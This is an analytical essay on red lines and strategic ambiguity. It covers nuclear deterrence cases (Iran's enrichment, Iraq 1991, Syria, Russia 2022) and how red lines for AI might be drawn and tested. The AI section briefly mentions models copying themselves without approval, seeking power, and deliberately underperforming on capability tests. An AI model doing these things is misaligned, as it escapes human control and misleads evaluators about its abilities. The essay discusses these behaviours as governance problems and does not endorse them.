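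Altman's *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence* (2018) explains the fait accompli with a robbery. A man with a gun can shoot someone and take his wallet, demand the wallet at gunpoint, or grab it and bet that the owner won't attack him to get it back. If he grabs it, he doesn't need a credible threat, and the owner then has to decide whether to start a fight.

Altman found that since 1918 states have gained territory far more often by seizing it than by pressing a rival into handing it over. Two-thirds of the seizures targeted a grey area, either an unclear stretch of border or an island between two countries. Of the 36 island seizures he counted, only Argentina's seizure of the Falklands led to war. Governments presumably seize territory when they expect to get away with it, so taking another island may be riskier than that record suggests.

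In Altman's theory, a line is vulnerable if it is arbitrary, imprecise, incomplete or unverifiable. Governments trying to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have run into all four problems.

Crossing an arbitrary line changes little. Uranium enriched to 21%, for example, is hardly more dangerous than uranium enriched to 20%, and few people would support a war over the difference.

A vague line uses words that the parties can read differently. In the 1960s Israel said that it would not be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons to the Middle East. When an American official asked in 1968 what that meant, Yitzhak Rabin, then Israel's ambassador in Washington, said that a country had not introduced a weapon if it had neither tested nor announced it.

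A red line that blocks only one route to a capability leaves other routes open. In the 1970s the United States worked to stop Pakistan from buying a French plant for extracting plutonium, but Pakistan built its bomb with enriched uranium instead.

A line is unverifiable when outsiders can't tell whether anyone has crossed it. Designing a warhead takes offices and computers that look like any others, and a small enrichment plant is fairly easy to hide.

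Fixing one weakness in a red line often makes another worse. A ban on nuclear tests is clear, and instruments around the world can detect a breach, but a country that tests a bomb already has one. A ban on all uranium enrichment applies much earlier on the way to a bomb, but it also forbids enriching fuel for power stations, so fewer countries will accept it.

Small steps are an especially effective way to exploit these weaknesses. Schelling joked that a child must have invented the tactic. Told to stay out of the water, he sits on the bank and puts his feet in. The previous section's inequality, under which a speaker enforces a line if *c* ≤ *v* + *La*, shows why the parent gives way. Suppose a line protects something worth 100 to the speaker, enforcing it costs 30 each time, and the audience cost of ignoring a recognised breach is 50.

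1. The rival could take everything at once, but the speaker would fight, because 100 is more than 30.
2. The rival takes a tenth instead. The line is vague, with *L* = 0.2, so enforcing it is worth only 10 + (0.2 × 50) = 20. The speaker lets it pass.
3. The rival waits until the new position seems normal and takes another tenth. The sum is the same, except that the speaker must now also explain why this step matters when the last one didn't.
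4. After ten steps the speaker has lost all 100, having refused each time to pay 30.

If the line is clear, so that *L* = 1, enforcing it against the first step is worth 60 and the speaker resists. A precise but arbitrary line falls in between, because the audience will agree that the rival crossed it but may still doubt that a tenth was worth a fight. A far-sighted speaker can also escape the trap by treating the first step as the start of all ten. This is easier at a conspicuous boundary, where everyone can see there is no other stopping place nearby.

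Countries seldom take territory in a series of small steps. Since 1918, only a few pairs of rivals fit this pattern, along with the several states that have occupied reefs and islets in the Spratly Islands. One likely reason is that the first seizure puts the victim on guard. Technical programmes suit the tactic better because engineers make small advances every week without anyone planning a provocation.

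### Netanyahu's line on Iran's uranium

Enrichment increases the proportion of uranium that is fissile. Power stations mostly use uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, and bombs usually need about 90%. The early stages take the most work, so a country with uranium at 20% has done most of the enrichment work needed for a bomb.

On 27 September 2012 Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, held up a cartoon of a bomb at the UN General Assembly and drew a red line across it. The line stood for the point at which Iran would have enough uranium enriched to 20% to make one bomb after further enrichment. Analysts put that at 240 to 250 kilograms of uranium in gas form. Netanyahu thought Iran might reach that point by the following spring or summer. He did not say what Israel would do if Iran crossed the line, though most listeners assumed an air strike.

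Two weeks later, Singh (2012) argued in *Defining Our Red Lines* that lines like this help diplomacy and prevent wars. He cited an estimate that Iran could be as little as two to four months from having enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb, and observed that the regime had proceeded carefully despite its bluster.

Iran continued to keep its stockpile below the line. International inspectors counted 135 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 20% in November 2012, 182 in May 2013 and 196 that November. By August 2013 Iran had made about 370 kilograms in total, but it had converted roughly half into an oxide for reactor fuel, which didn't count toward the limit. With some time and effort, Iran could have turned the oxide back into gas.

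Iran also installed thousands more centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, including a faster model. In October 2013, the institute whose earlier estimate Singh had cited calculated that Iran would need at least 1 to 1.6 months to produce enough uranium for a bomb. Iran had stayed within Netanyahu's limit while roughly halving the warning time it was meant to protect. The limit was precise and inspectors could check it, but it was incomplete because it didn't cover centrifuges.

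It is hard to say how much the line restrained Iran, because Iran had begun converting its 20% uranium before the speech, it wanted fuel for a research reactor, and sanctions were cutting into its oil income. In November 2013 it agreed to stop enriching to 20%, and a fuller agreement in 2015 capped its stockpile at 300 kilograms enriched to no more than 3.67%.

Scholars also doubted that the line was in the right place. Barack Obama drew his line at an Iranian nuclear weapon, while Netanyahu drew his at the capability to make one. Hymans and Gratias argue that Netanyahu's position implicitly assumed that enough highly enriched uranium is essentially the same as a bomb. Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, thought that early efforts to stop Iran had concentrated too much on a single line, partly because officials like indicators they can count.

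After the United States left the agreement in 2018, American officials again began talking about how quickly Iran could produce enough uranium for a bomb. Nephew (2019), in *The New Red Line on Iran Will Fail*, called such timelines arbitrary. He expected that if Iran tried to build a bomb, it would more likely use hidden sites than the ones inspectors were watching, and he thought keeping the inspectors' access mattered more than the timelines.

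Iran resumed enriching uranium to 20% in 2021 and soon reached 60%. The American envoy said Washington would not "sit idly by" if Iran's advances got "too close for comfort". By then, according to *A Redline for Iran?* (Brewer and Miller, 2021), Iran was probably about a month from having enough uranium for a bomb, and the United States still had to work out which advances were worth threatening force to prevent. During 2022 Iran's stock of 20% uranium passed the amount Netanyahu had drawn on his cartoon, and no air strike followed. The American Interest's *Why "Red Lines" Are a Bad Idea for Dealing with Iran* had warned that governments lose credibility when their red lines keep shifting.

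In June 2025, when Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, Israel attacked its nuclear sites and the United States joined the attack. Brewer (2026) points out in *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* that being close to a bomb invites a preventive attack, though a country in that position may hope its enemies will hold back for fear of pushing it into building one. Iran had spent more than a decade judging how near it could safely go, and it could not tell from any published quantity of uranium where the limit was. By the end of 2025, inspectors could no longer verify how much of the 60% uranium remained.

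### What an AI line can limit

Netanyahu's red line could be measured in kilograms of enriched uranium, but AI capability is harder to measure. A red line on AI may limit uses, behaviours, capabilities or inputs, meaning what goes into building a system.

| The line limits | Example | How an outsider might check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | No AI decision to launch nuclear weapons | Records, inspections, investigations after an incident | Secrecy; unclear meaning of a "human decision" |
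| Behaviours | No copying itself without human approval | Activity logs; tests that give the system an opportunity | Good behaviour in tests may not last |
| Capabilities | No ability to carry out a serious cyberattack alone | Tests by the developer or an independent evaluator | Tests can miss abilities; cut-offs are often arbitrary |
| Inputs | No unregistered training run above a set amount of computing | Chips, electricity use, data-centre records | The same computing power buys more ability over time |

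Lists of red lines often mix limits on behaviour with limits on capability. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from a series of meetings between scientists called the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), proposes that no AI system should take actions to "unduly" increase its power, which limits behaviour. It also proposes that no system should be *able* to copy or improve itself without human approval and help, which limits capability. A model that could copy itself this way but never had would cross this line, though it would not cross one that only banned the act of copying.

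Copying is at least a recognisable event, but power-seeking is much harder to define, as *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* acknowledges. A system might write a persuasive answer or ask for more computing power to finish its user's task, and neither is obviously sinister. The essay suggests marking one boundary for clearly acceptable conduct and another for clearly unacceptable conduct, then studying cases to narrow the grey area between them.

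Some lines are hard to treat that way because whether a system crosses them depends on who is using it. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* calls for prohibited behaviour to be well defined and measurable, but concedes that "advising on weapons of mass destruction" is hard to define, because useful advice depends on what the user intends and already knows. A paragraph that a virologist would find trivial might give an amateur the missing step, or the amateur might be unable to follow it.

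Even with a perfect definition, good behaviour is hard to prove. If a model passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure, statisticians can conclude with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about three in 1,000. At a million tasks a day, that could still mean nearly 3,000 failures. Attackers also search for prompts that make a model misbehave, so ordinary tests may understate the risk. The essay on the OECD's site calls for proof in advance but expresses doubt that developers of today's language models could supply it.

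Computing power is easier to measure than capability. IDAIS wants governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing or capability, and the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. But as with Netanyahu's red line, a developer can make progress toward a dangerous capability without crossing a computing threshold. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every eight months, then after two years a developer could reach the same ability with an eighth of the computing and stay far below the threshold. Developers can also improve a finished model by giving it better tools or more time to reason, neither of which adds to the training total.

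The closest thing in AI to a rule of "no gas" is probably a ban on certain uses, such as letting a machine launch nuclear weapons. General ability rises without a clear point at which to draw a line. A commenter on *Smokey, This Is Not 'Nam*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attributes this to progress being both steady and uneven, since models can ace benchmarks long before they are dangerous in a way that would make a useful red line. OpenAI's proposal to measure models by perplexity, a score for how well they predict text, would provide a number but no natural place to stop. MAIM, a proposal for states to threaten sabotage against a rival's bid for AI dominance, faces the same difficulty, since the rival would have to know which advance would provoke sabotage.

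### Three readings from 2026

A capability test usually shows the minimum a model can do. A model that breaks into a well-defended system has shown that it can. If it fails, it may be too weak, or the testers may have given it poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools. It might also have underperformed deliberately. Evaluators are therefore often more confident that a model can do something than that it can't.

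OpenAI had difficulty determining whether GPT-6 Astra had crossed one of the company's own limits. Under the 2025 version of its safety policy, a model reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if, for example, it could find and build working attacks on many well-defended critical systems without human help. "Many" and "well-defended" leave plenty of room for judgement. On 7 August 2026, the company said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached that level, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. On 1 September, it classed the model as Critical in *Path to Astra*. For the 25 days in between, the public knew only that Astra might have crossed the line. A treaty or a rival's threat that depended on the same line would have needed a rule for what to do during that period of uncertainty.

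Anthropic's reading of its chemical and biological thresholds depended on wording as much as on tests. In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company said that without safeguards Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel chemical or biological weapons. Both statements can be true, because a model might help a capable group make a known weapon without helping anyone invent a new one. But IDAIS would forbid any system that "substantially" increases people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. An outsider could reasonably conclude that Mythos 5 had crossed the IDAIS line, even if Anthropic truthfully reported that it had not crossed CB-2.

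METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a measure that looks more like a standard physical unit. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026 METR published three incompatible time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and did not consider the figures robust. It had already warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. If a government had set a limit between the lowest and highest figures, the model would have been legal by the lowest and illegal by the highest. METR deserves credit for its candour, but a company seeking to release the model would prefer the lowest figure.

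### Is it better to leave the line vague?

Given these difficulties, a speaker might prefer not to name a number, because a precise line can seem to permit everything short of it. The standard diplomatic example is Dean Acheson's speech of January 1950, in which the US secretary of state described an American defence perimeter that left out South Korea. North Korea invaded the South that June. Historians doubt that the speech made much difference, since North Korea had sought Soviet support for an invasion well before it, but diplomats have been wary of publishing perimeters ever since.

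Iran's record supports this argument better. In *Blocking the Breakout*, a paper for a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, Noronha (2024) wanted the United States to set a firm limit without making it too precise. A precise limit may also turn out to be in the wrong place. A limit on computing power chosen in 2023 reflects what people then thought a dangerous model would need, and a speaker who corrects it later may look weak, even if the correction is sensible.

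In *Drawing Red Lines Right* (2014), the French strategist Bruno Tertrais recognises that a red line can seem to permit lesser provocations, but he advises against being vague about both the line and the response. If a rival doesn't know what would provoke the speaker or what the speaker would do, it has little to go on except its own hopes. A vague line is also a poor fit for AI companies, because a company racing its competitors will tend to interpret an unclear limit in its own favour, and its engineers need to know during a training run whether to stop it.

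A precise line can seem to permit everything below it. A speaker can often meet this worry by keeping the line precise but setting it below the point of danger. Suppose that a model becomes dangerous at 100 on some scale, that tests may understate its score by up to 20, that developers test every three months, and that ability rises by 5 points a month. A model that scores 65 could really be at 85 and could reach 100 by the next test, so the line should be set at 65. A rival that stops just below that line will not have a dangerous model.

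But with this margin, if the tests were in fact accurate, the developer would stop seven months before its model became dangerous, while a competitor with no such line could keep developing during those months. More frequent testing would reduce the margin. Monthly tests, for example, would move the line up to 75.

Under a precautionary trigger, the speaker commits to act once testers can no longer rule out that a model is dangerous, without waiting for proof that it is. With this rule, the 25 days of doubt about Astra would have counted as a crossing from the start. The rule also removes some of the reward for weak testing, because a developer that runs poor tests can rule out less. But someone still has to decide how much evidence is enough to rule out danger, and a company judging its own model can always decide that it has enough.

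A precise red line can miss some of the conduct it is meant to prevent. The Chemical Weapons Convention addresses this by combining exact lists of chemicals with a general ban on any toxic chemical meant for a forbidden purpose. A new nerve agent made as a weapon is therefore banned even if it appears on no list. An AI agreement could likewise set a threshold for computing power and also forbid developers from reaching a given capability by other means. The general ban would be vague in borderline cases, but it would cover developers who reached the capability while staying below the threshold.

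Margins and early triggers will produce false alarms, and after several of them the people who set the line will want to move it. David Manheim, a critic of unenforceable AI red lines, tells a joke about a reservoir with a sign that forbids drinking below a certain level. When the water gets too low, the managers move the sign down five feet and call it "restructuring the baseline". Moving a line is sometimes justified, because better tests can show that the margin was too wide. To judge whether a change is justified, outsiders need to see the test results and the reasons for it before the new line takes effect.

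## Leaving the response unstated: when strategic ambiguity works

Governments often leave the penalty unstated, warning of "serious consequences" or saying that all options are on the table. Strategists call deliberately leaving either a line or a response unstated "strategic ambiguity". Leaving the response unstated has far better defenders than leaving the line unstated.

For decades the United States used strategic ambiguity to deter chemical and biological attacks. Under a doctrine of "calculated ambiguity", its officials promised an "absolutely overwhelming" response to such an attack without saying whether it would be nuclear. William Cohen, then defence secretary, said in 1998 that keeping potential attackers unsure made the country safer. Sagan (2000), in *Why the United States Should Not Use Nuclear Threats*, disputes the premise that deterrence needs uncertainty. He argues that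 it needs an attacker to calculate that the penalty, multiplied by the chance of suffering it, exceeds the gain.

### What an unnamed response is worth

The same multiplication gives a rough estimate of what a speaker loses by being ambiguous. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a target would gain 20 by crossing a line and that the speaker has three possible responses.

| Response | Likelihood if the target crosses | Cost to the target | Expected loss |
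|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 90% | 15 | 13.5 |
| Middle | 50% | 50 | 25 |
| Extreme | 10% | 150 | 15 |
| Unnamed, with the target weighing all three equally | | | about 17.8 |

If the speaker names the middle response, the target doesn't cross, because its expected loss of 25 exceeds the 20 it would gain. If the speaker names nothing, the target averages the three responses, expects to lose about 17.8, and crosses. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so a speaker who stays silent gives up its best threat. Silence still makes the target expect a larger loss than naming the mild or the extreme response would, so it is a kind of insurance for a speaker who doesn't know what the target fears most.

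The target may not think the three responses are equally likely. If it thinks there is a 60% chance that the speaker has the middle response in mind, and a 20% chance for each of the others, it expects to lose 20.7 and holds back. A threat that leaves the response unnamed therefore works better when the target can mostly guess what the response would be.

Defenders of ambiguity often reply that people fear the unknown. This favors silence over the best named response only if the target dislikes not knowing as such, perhaps because it has to spend money preparing for all three responses at once, or because it imagines something both likelier and harsher than anything the speaker is considering. Fear of large losses isn't enough. Suppose the target dreads catastrophe so much that it counts a loss of 150 as 300. The unnamed threat then feels like a loss of 22.8, which deters, but naming the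 extreme response would feel like a loss of 30 and deter more strongly.

Silence can also be the better choice if naming a response would weaken it. Suppose that the target, once it knew about the middle response, could prepare well enough to cut its loss from 50 to 30. Naming that response would then threaten the target with an expected loss of only 15, and silence would be the speaker's best option. Naming a response can also weaken the threat if allies or voters object so loudly to the plan that the speaker becomes less likely to carry it out. Most serious arguments for ambiguity claim that naming a response weakens it in ways like these.

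### Reasons for keeping quiet

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) describes how proving that a threat is real can help the enemy counter it. A government that shows it has a weapon able to beat an enemy's defences may have to reveal enough for the enemy to build better ones. Stationing troops in a disputed area proves a willingness to fight there but also reveals their location. The argument is strong for a secret software flaw, which the target could repair once it knew about it, so it is relevant to threats to sabotage a rival's AI project. It is weaker for bombers and missiles that the target has been watching for years.

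Leaders also value their freedom to decide later. *The Cost of Empty Threats*, which found little sign of audience costs in real crises, draws on an older survey of twentieth-century crises in which warnings of unspecified "grave consequences" were far more common than threats of a named military sanction. The paper explains that leaders make threats partly to find out how much risk the other side will run, and a leader who has already promised an air strike finds out too late. Naming the strike can also put the target's honour at stake along with the leader's, so that complying looks like surrender.

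A vague threat also gives a government ways to back down. It can say afterwards that the other side's missiles weren't the offensive kind, or that boycotting an Olympic Games was the consequence it had threatened. But a rival that foresees these excuses will discount the threat.

A coalition has reason to be vague because its members may disagree about the response. Ten governments that would all sign a warning of "serious consequences" might split over a bombing campaign, and a public split would encourage the target. A firm promise can also embolden an ally to pick a fight, since the ally may expect support whatever it does. These are reasonable worries, but vagueness only postpones the argument among allies to the worst time, when a response is due.

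Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, defend ambiguity with a formal model, although the small country in it hides whether it has advanced weapons, not what it would do with them. A big power must decide whether to attack the small country. If inspections revealed everything, an opportunistic big power would attack whenever the country was unarmed, so the country would have a strong reason to arm. Without inspections, the big power's doubt gives an unarmed country some protection, so it may decide not to buy weapons at all.

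Some invented numbers show how much doubt is needed to deter an attack. Suppose the big power gains 20 by attacking but loses 60 if the small country turns out to be armed, and loses 10 if it leaves an armed country alone. If *q* is the chance that the country is armed, attacking is worth 20 − 60*q* and holding back is worth −10*q*. The big power does better by holding back when *q* is above 40%. Doubt can therefore protect an unarmed country, but only if countries in its position really do have weapons often enough.

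The protection is also unreliable. In the model, some big powers attack countries they would have left alone if they had known the truth. Baliga and Sjöström mention Saddam Hussein, who had no weapons of mass destruction by the late 1990s but refused to remove all doubt because he thought doing so would encourage his enemies to attack. The United States invaded Iraq anyway in 2003, using those doubts as its main public argument.

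### The threat that leaves something to chance

Schelling's general rule is against ambiguity, although people often cite him in support of it. A speaker should threaten that he *will* act, because saying that he *may* act admits that he is free not to. If the rival then crosses the line and the speaker does nothing, this confirms the rival's suspicion that he would not act.

Schelling made an exception for threats whose outcome the speaker doesn't fully control. If someone in a rowing boat threatens to tip it over unless his companion rows, she won't believe him, since both would drown. If he starts rocking the boat, she may well start rowing. He has created a real risk of drowning them both without deciding to do it, and she can end that risk by rowing. Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance", and his main example was the danger that a small war between nuclear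 powers would grow into a general one that neither side had chosen.

The risk can be small. Suppose that a rival gains 1 by crossing a line and loses *X* in a disaster. A chance *p* of disaster deters the rival if *pX* is greater than 1 − *p*, which is the same as

*p* > 1 / (1 + *X*).

If *X* is 19, any risk above 5% is enough.

Threatening a small risk of disaster may even be better than threatening certain disaster, because threats sometimes fail unexpectedly, as when the rival mishears or wants the prize more than anyone thought. Suppose that either threat fails one time in ten, that the speaker gains 1 when it works, and that the speaker, like the rival, would lose 19 in a disaster. A threat of certain disaster is then worth 0.9 − (0.1 × 19) = −1 on average, so the speaker would do better to say nothing. A threat that carries a 6% risk is worth 0.9 − (0.1 × 0.06 × 19), or about 0.79.

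None of this helps a government that merely warns of consequences, because its rival knows that the government will choose the response itself, with time to deliberate. Schelling insists that nobody can raise the risk of war just by announcing that it was 2% yesterday and is 7% today. A leader has to do something that makes events harder to control, such as sending troops into a contested area.

A threat of this kind also stays more credible after it fails to deter. A rival who crosses a line and sees a leader choose to do nothing learns that the leader may not act next time either. When the punishment is left to chance, escaping it once is like surviving a round of Russian roulette, which doesn't make the next round any safer.

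### The commitment trap

According to Sagan, an adversary weighs five things when it hears a nuclear threat: the interests at stake, the likely harm from retaliation in return, the leader's general reputation, how legitimate the world would find the response, and what the leader would lose by not following through. The adversary can estimate the first four before anyone speaks. A threat changes only the last, so it adds to deterrence only by giving the leader more to lose by backing down. If deterrence fails, that pressure might lead the leader to use nuclear weapons when they otherwise would not have. Sagan calls this the commitment trap, and he thinks a vague threat can create it as well as an explicit one.

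His strongest example is Cuba. In September 1962 Kennedy warned that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles on the island, without saying what he would do. When American spy planes found the missiles in October, Kennedy told his advisers that he should have said he didn't care. He felt he had to act because he had already said he wouldn't accept them.

In a reply to Sagan quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Tertrais argues that a president who never promised a nuclear response can't be trapped into giving one, though he advised against being vague about the line and the response together. Another critic, Susan Martin, added that failing to impose the threatened punishment damages a reputation, but imposing it by different means does not. In *Correspondence*, an exchange that followed his article, Sagan stood by his claim that vague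 and clear threats both carry the danger of such a trap.

The experiment with the fictional President Smith supports the critics, at least about voters. After the vague threat, participants disapproved of Smith more when he used nuclear weapons than when he used conventional force, and neither kind of threat made them more likely to want a nuclear strike. Leaders may still feel trapped by their threats, as Kennedy apparently did, even when voters would gladly let them back down.

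But if a vague threat leaves the president entirely free, as Tertrais's reply implies, it gives an adversary little new reason to fear a nuclear response. Defenders of calculated ambiguity can claim a lot of extra deterrence or complete freedom afterwards, but it is hard to see how they could have both unless the adversary overestimates how committed the president is, and such a bluff may not work twice.

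Sagan's remedy in 2000 was to name the type of response. He argued that the United States should promise prompt and devastating conventional retaliation and stop hinting at a nuclear response. In a later essay, he proposed replacing ambiguous nuclear threats against biological attacks and cyberattacks with "deterrence by denial", which means persuading attackers that they would fail.

### Iraq, 1991

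On 9 January 1991, six days before a UN deadline for Iraq to leave Kuwait, the US secretary of state, James Baker, met Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, in Geneva. Baker brought a letter from President George Bush to Saddam Hussein that set three red lines and threatened the same unspecified response for crossing any of them. Bush wrote that the United States would not tolerate the use of chemical or biological weapons or the destruction of Kuwait's oil fields, and that he would hold Saddam responsible for terrorism against the coalition. If Saddam ordered "unconscionable actions of this sort", he and his country would pay "a terrible price". The White House published the letter three days later.

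Face to face, Baker was more specific about one of them. He told Aziz that if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons, the American objective would expand from freeing Kuwait to also eliminating the Iraqi regime. That threat reflected real policy. Baker wrote in his memoirs that he had also deliberately left the impression that a nuclear response was possible, although Bush had ruled that out the month before.

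Other American officials found it hard to stay ambiguous, and an Iraqi analyst could have found support in their statements for almost any conclusion. General Norman Schwarzkopf told reporters that the rules would "probably change" if Iraq used weapons of mass destruction. Walter Boomer, who commanded the US Marines there, promised "something worse, something terrible" and later admitted that he had made it up. Vice-President Dan Quayle said that he couldn't imagine Bush using nuclear weapons, then added that one never rules out options.

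Iraq did not use chemical or biological weapons in the war, but it ordered terrorist attacks on American targets, and its troops set fire to Kuwait's oil fields. The published threat was the same for all three lines, so its vagueness can't explain why Iraq crossed two of them and not the third. What Iraq stood to gain from crossing each line differed, as did the penalty it probably expected.

Several Iraqis later credited the nuclear threat with deterring Iraq from using chemical weapons. Wafic al-Samarrai, who ran Iraqi military intelligence, said his staff had told Saddam that the Americans would certainly use nuclear weapons. Sagan gives good reasons to treat such accounts with caution. Presenting Iraq as a victim of nuclear blackmail could win it sympathy abroad. At home, it sounded better for Iraq's leaders to say they had spared the nation from a nuclear holocaust than to admit they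 had feared for themselves. If they were mainly afraid for themselves, the explicit threat to the regime was what deterred them. The coalition's protective suits and the speed of the ground war, which lasted about 100 hours, may also have made chemical weapons look less useful.

Ambiguity did help Bush in this case. In a secret directive of 15 January, he made replacing Iraq's leadership an explicit goal if Iraq crossed any of the three lines. Iraq crossed two, and Bush stopped the war with Saddam still in power. Many people criticised that decision, but few accused Bush of failing to carry out a threat, because he had never told the public what the "terrible price" was.

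After Bush and Baker revealed in their memoirs that the nuclear hint was empty, the next president to make the same hint would seem to be bluffing too. Sagan expected this to push future leaders towards more explicit nuclear threats.

### Syria, 2012 to 2018

Barack Obama was vague about both the line and the response. On 20 August 2012 he told reporters that seeing "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized" in Syria's civil war would cross a red line and change his "calculus". He spoke of "enormous consequences" but did not say what they would be.

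That December, American intelligence officers thought Syrian forces were preparing chemical weapons for use. Obama repeated his warning in public, and American officials said sharper private messages had gone to Damascus through Russia and other governments. They said the preparations stopped. If they were right, a vague public threat backed by a clearer private one may have worked for a while.

Syria then crossed the line in small steps. By June 2013 the White House had concluded that Syrian government forces had used the nerve agent sarin several times on a small scale, killing perhaps 100 to 150 people. Obama responded by promising the rebels more help, including military support. On 21 August, rockets carrying sarin hit Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus, killing more than 1,400 people by the American government's count.

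Until then, Washington and its allies had not had to decide what the consequences would be. The British parliament voted against joining a strike. Obama asked Congress for approval, which it seemed likely to refuse. His secretary of state, John Kerry, tried to reassure a nervous public by calling the planned strike "unbelievably small". That may have made the strike easier to support at home, but Kerry was also telling the Syrian president, Bashar al-Assad, that he could probably survive it.

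At the same press conference, Kerry remarked that Assad could avoid an attack by handing over all his chemical weapons. Russia took up the idea and Syria agreed within days. The roughly 1,300 tonnes of chemicals that Syria declared were out of the country by June 2014.

Obama's critics usually treat the episode as proof that empty threats destroy credibility, while his defenders point to the 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons Syria gave up, but the two sides are judging different threats. The vague warning of 2012 failed to deter Syria from using chemical weapons. The threat of September 2013 largely succeeded in making Syria give them up, although Schelling thought compelling an action was normally harder than deterring one. By then American destroyers were in the eastern Mediterranean, the demand was clear, and Assad had an assurance that complying would spare him a strike.

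Specificity alone probably does not explain the difference. Russia badly wanted to prevent an American attack, and Assad could keep fighting with conventional weapons. We also cannot know whether a precise threat in 2012 would have prevented the Ghouta attack. Obama was plainly reluctant to enter another war in the Middle East, and Assad could have doubted an explicit threat of air strikes for the same reason he doubted "enormous consequences".

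Syria also kept some of its chemicals. In April 2017 its air force dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun. Three days later Donald Trump, who had publicly urged Obama in 2013 not to attack Syria, fired 59 cruise missiles at the airbase used for the attack. After a chlorine attack on Douma in April 2018, the United States, Britain and France struck three sites.

The 2017 strike showed publicly what "consequences" meant, but it didn't prevent the attack on Douma a year later. One likely reason is that Assad had learned how severe the response would be and decided he could withstand it, like the target in the illustration that faces a 90% chance of a mild response. Reports of chemical attacks became much rarer after 2018, but by then the government had recaptured most of the rebel areas around Damascus and had less use for chemical weapons.

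### Russia, 2022

In September 2022, with his army losing ground in Ukraine, Vladimir Putin threatened to use nuclear weapons. On the 25th, Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, warned Russia in television interviews of "catastrophic consequences" and said that the United States would respond "decisively". Axios' *U.S. officials warn the Kremlin over nuclear weapons talk* (2022) reported that Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, refused to describe the consequences in public. But Sullivan said that American officials had been "clear and specific" with the Kremlin in private about what the response would involve, according to CBS News' *Transcript* (2022), so the threat was ambiguous mostly to the rest of the world.

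Some of what Washington told Moscow privately has since become public. The Arms Control Association's *Russian Officials Talk Nuclear War, U.S. Intelligence Says* quotes the Pentagon's bland public summary of a call on 21 October between the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, and his Russian counterpart, Sergei Shoigu, which mentioned "the importance of maintaining lines of communication". ABC News' *US scrambled to urge Putin not to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine* describes the journalist Bob Woodward's later, more detailed account of an October call. According to Woodward, Austin reminded Shoigu that the United States had withheld certain weapons from Ukraine and limited how it could use others, and said that Washington would reconsider those limits if Russia used a nuclear weapon. Austin added that China, India, Turkey and Israel would isolate Russia.

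According to Euromaidan Press' *US warned Russia it would “be very, very sorry”*, Rob Bauer, a Dutch admiral who then chaired NATO's military committee, has said on the record that Washington also warned Russia of destruction by conventional forces. All these accounts come from the side that made the threat, whose officials have an interest in remembering it as firm and precise.

The detailed private warning did not immediately ease tensions. According to CBS News, Shoigu replied that he didn't take kindly to being threatened, and Austin answered that he didn't make threats. Russia soon began falsely claiming that Ukraine was about to use a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material. In November, the CIA director met the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service in Ankara to deliver another warning.

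Russia did not use a nuclear weapon, but it may never have intended to, it may have found no target worth using one on, or China's objections may have mattered more than America's. *US Thought Risk of Russia Using a Nuclear Weapon Was at 50%* cites Woodward's report that American officials at one point put the risk at 50%. Even if they were right, an event with a 50% chance fails to happen half the time without anyone preventing it. And if the American warning did help, ambiguity contributed little, because the Kremlin reportedly knew much of what the public didn't. Public silence probably helped in another way, by avoiding a public challenge to Putin and an argument among the allies about what each would do.

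Russia also made vague threats against NATO in the same war. Bauer said that if Russia had not had nuclear weapons, NATO would have entered the war "pretty quickly". But Russian hints of escalation didn't stop the United States from sending Ukraine more than $15 billion in weapons by September 2022. NATO supplied arms in small steps, none of which would have been worth a nuclear war to Russia, though a direct NATO attack on its forces might have been.

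NATO was far more explicit about its own territory. Sawada and colleagues recount that in 2022 its secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, said the whole alliance would respond to an attack on one ally and that he wanted to leave "no room for miscalculation or misunderstanding". NATO had about 40,000 troops under its command in the east to support that promise. It had no such commitment to Ukraine, and the United States chose vaguer words there. A target that notices this pattern may take an unnamed response as a sign that the speaker hasn't decided on one.

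### When the target had reason to believe it

Across the three cases, unstated responses were most believable when the target knew what the speaker could do, could see that the speaker cared, and received more detail in private, and when everyone would have recognised a breach.

| Line | Known means | Visible will | Private detail | Recognisable breach | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq: chemical or biological attack | Yes | Strong | Yes, a threat to the regime | Yes | Held |
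| Iraq: burning the oil fields | Yes | Weaker | Little known | Yes | Crossed |
| Iraq: terrorism | Yes | Weaker | Little known | Not always | Crossed |
| Syria: chemical weapons, 2012–13 | Yes | Doubtful | Some | Only for a large attack | Crossed |
| Russia: nuclear use in Ukraine | Yes | Fairly strong | Yes, by American accounts | Yes | Held |

The table is suggestive at best. It covers only five red lines, all drawn by the most powerful speaker in the world, and anyone filling in the "will" column already knows how each case ended. The reasons behind the conditions support them better than the pattern in the table does.

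A target that knows what weapons the other side has can expect severe harm even when the response is left unstated. Iraq could count the coalition's aircraft, and Russia had followed American weapons for decades, so neither needed a list of possible responses. If the means are unfamiliar, the target has to believe in the weapon as well as in the other side's will to use it.

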